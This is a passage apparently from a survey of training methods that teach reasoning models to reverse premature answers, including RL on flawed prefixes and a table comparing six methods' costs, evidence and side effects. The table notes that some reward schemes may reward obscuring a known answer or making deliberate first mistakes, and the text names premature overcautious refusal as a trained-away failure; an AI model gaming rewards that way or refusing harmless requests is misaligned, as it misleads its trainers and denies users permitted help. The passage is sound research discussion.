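A related method rewards the whole response instead. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) starts some training responses with flawed reasoning from another model and uses reinforcement learning to teach recovery. The flawed reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The model therefore practises reversing premature compliance and also premature refusal, which Young's penalty does not cover.

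### Cost, evidence and side effects

Of these methods, only progressive confidence shaping has been tested by measuring how early the model could answer before and after the change. The methods that use resets, failed beginnings or restarts improved accuracy or recovery, but the models may still commit as early as before.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Strength of the evidence | Known or likely side effect |
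|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive confidence shaping | reward | up to 60 short forced answers per response | large gain on one puzzle, smaller gains elsewhere | may reward obscuring a known answer |
| Revision bonus | reward | a check and a revision in the response | no test of when answers settle | may reward deliberate first mistakes |
| SRPO | starting text | 1.5 times GRPO's training time | good on programming, uneven elsewhere | less training for the opening itself |
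| Failure-prefix conditioning | starting text | many samples to find suitable cuts | good, with a control on the same problems | less use of correct early reasoning |
| Re² | starting text and reward | extra attempts when answering | gains on five models | can do worse with few attempts |
| Recovery penalties | reward and starting text | a supply of harmful beginnings | theory only | larger change from the base model |
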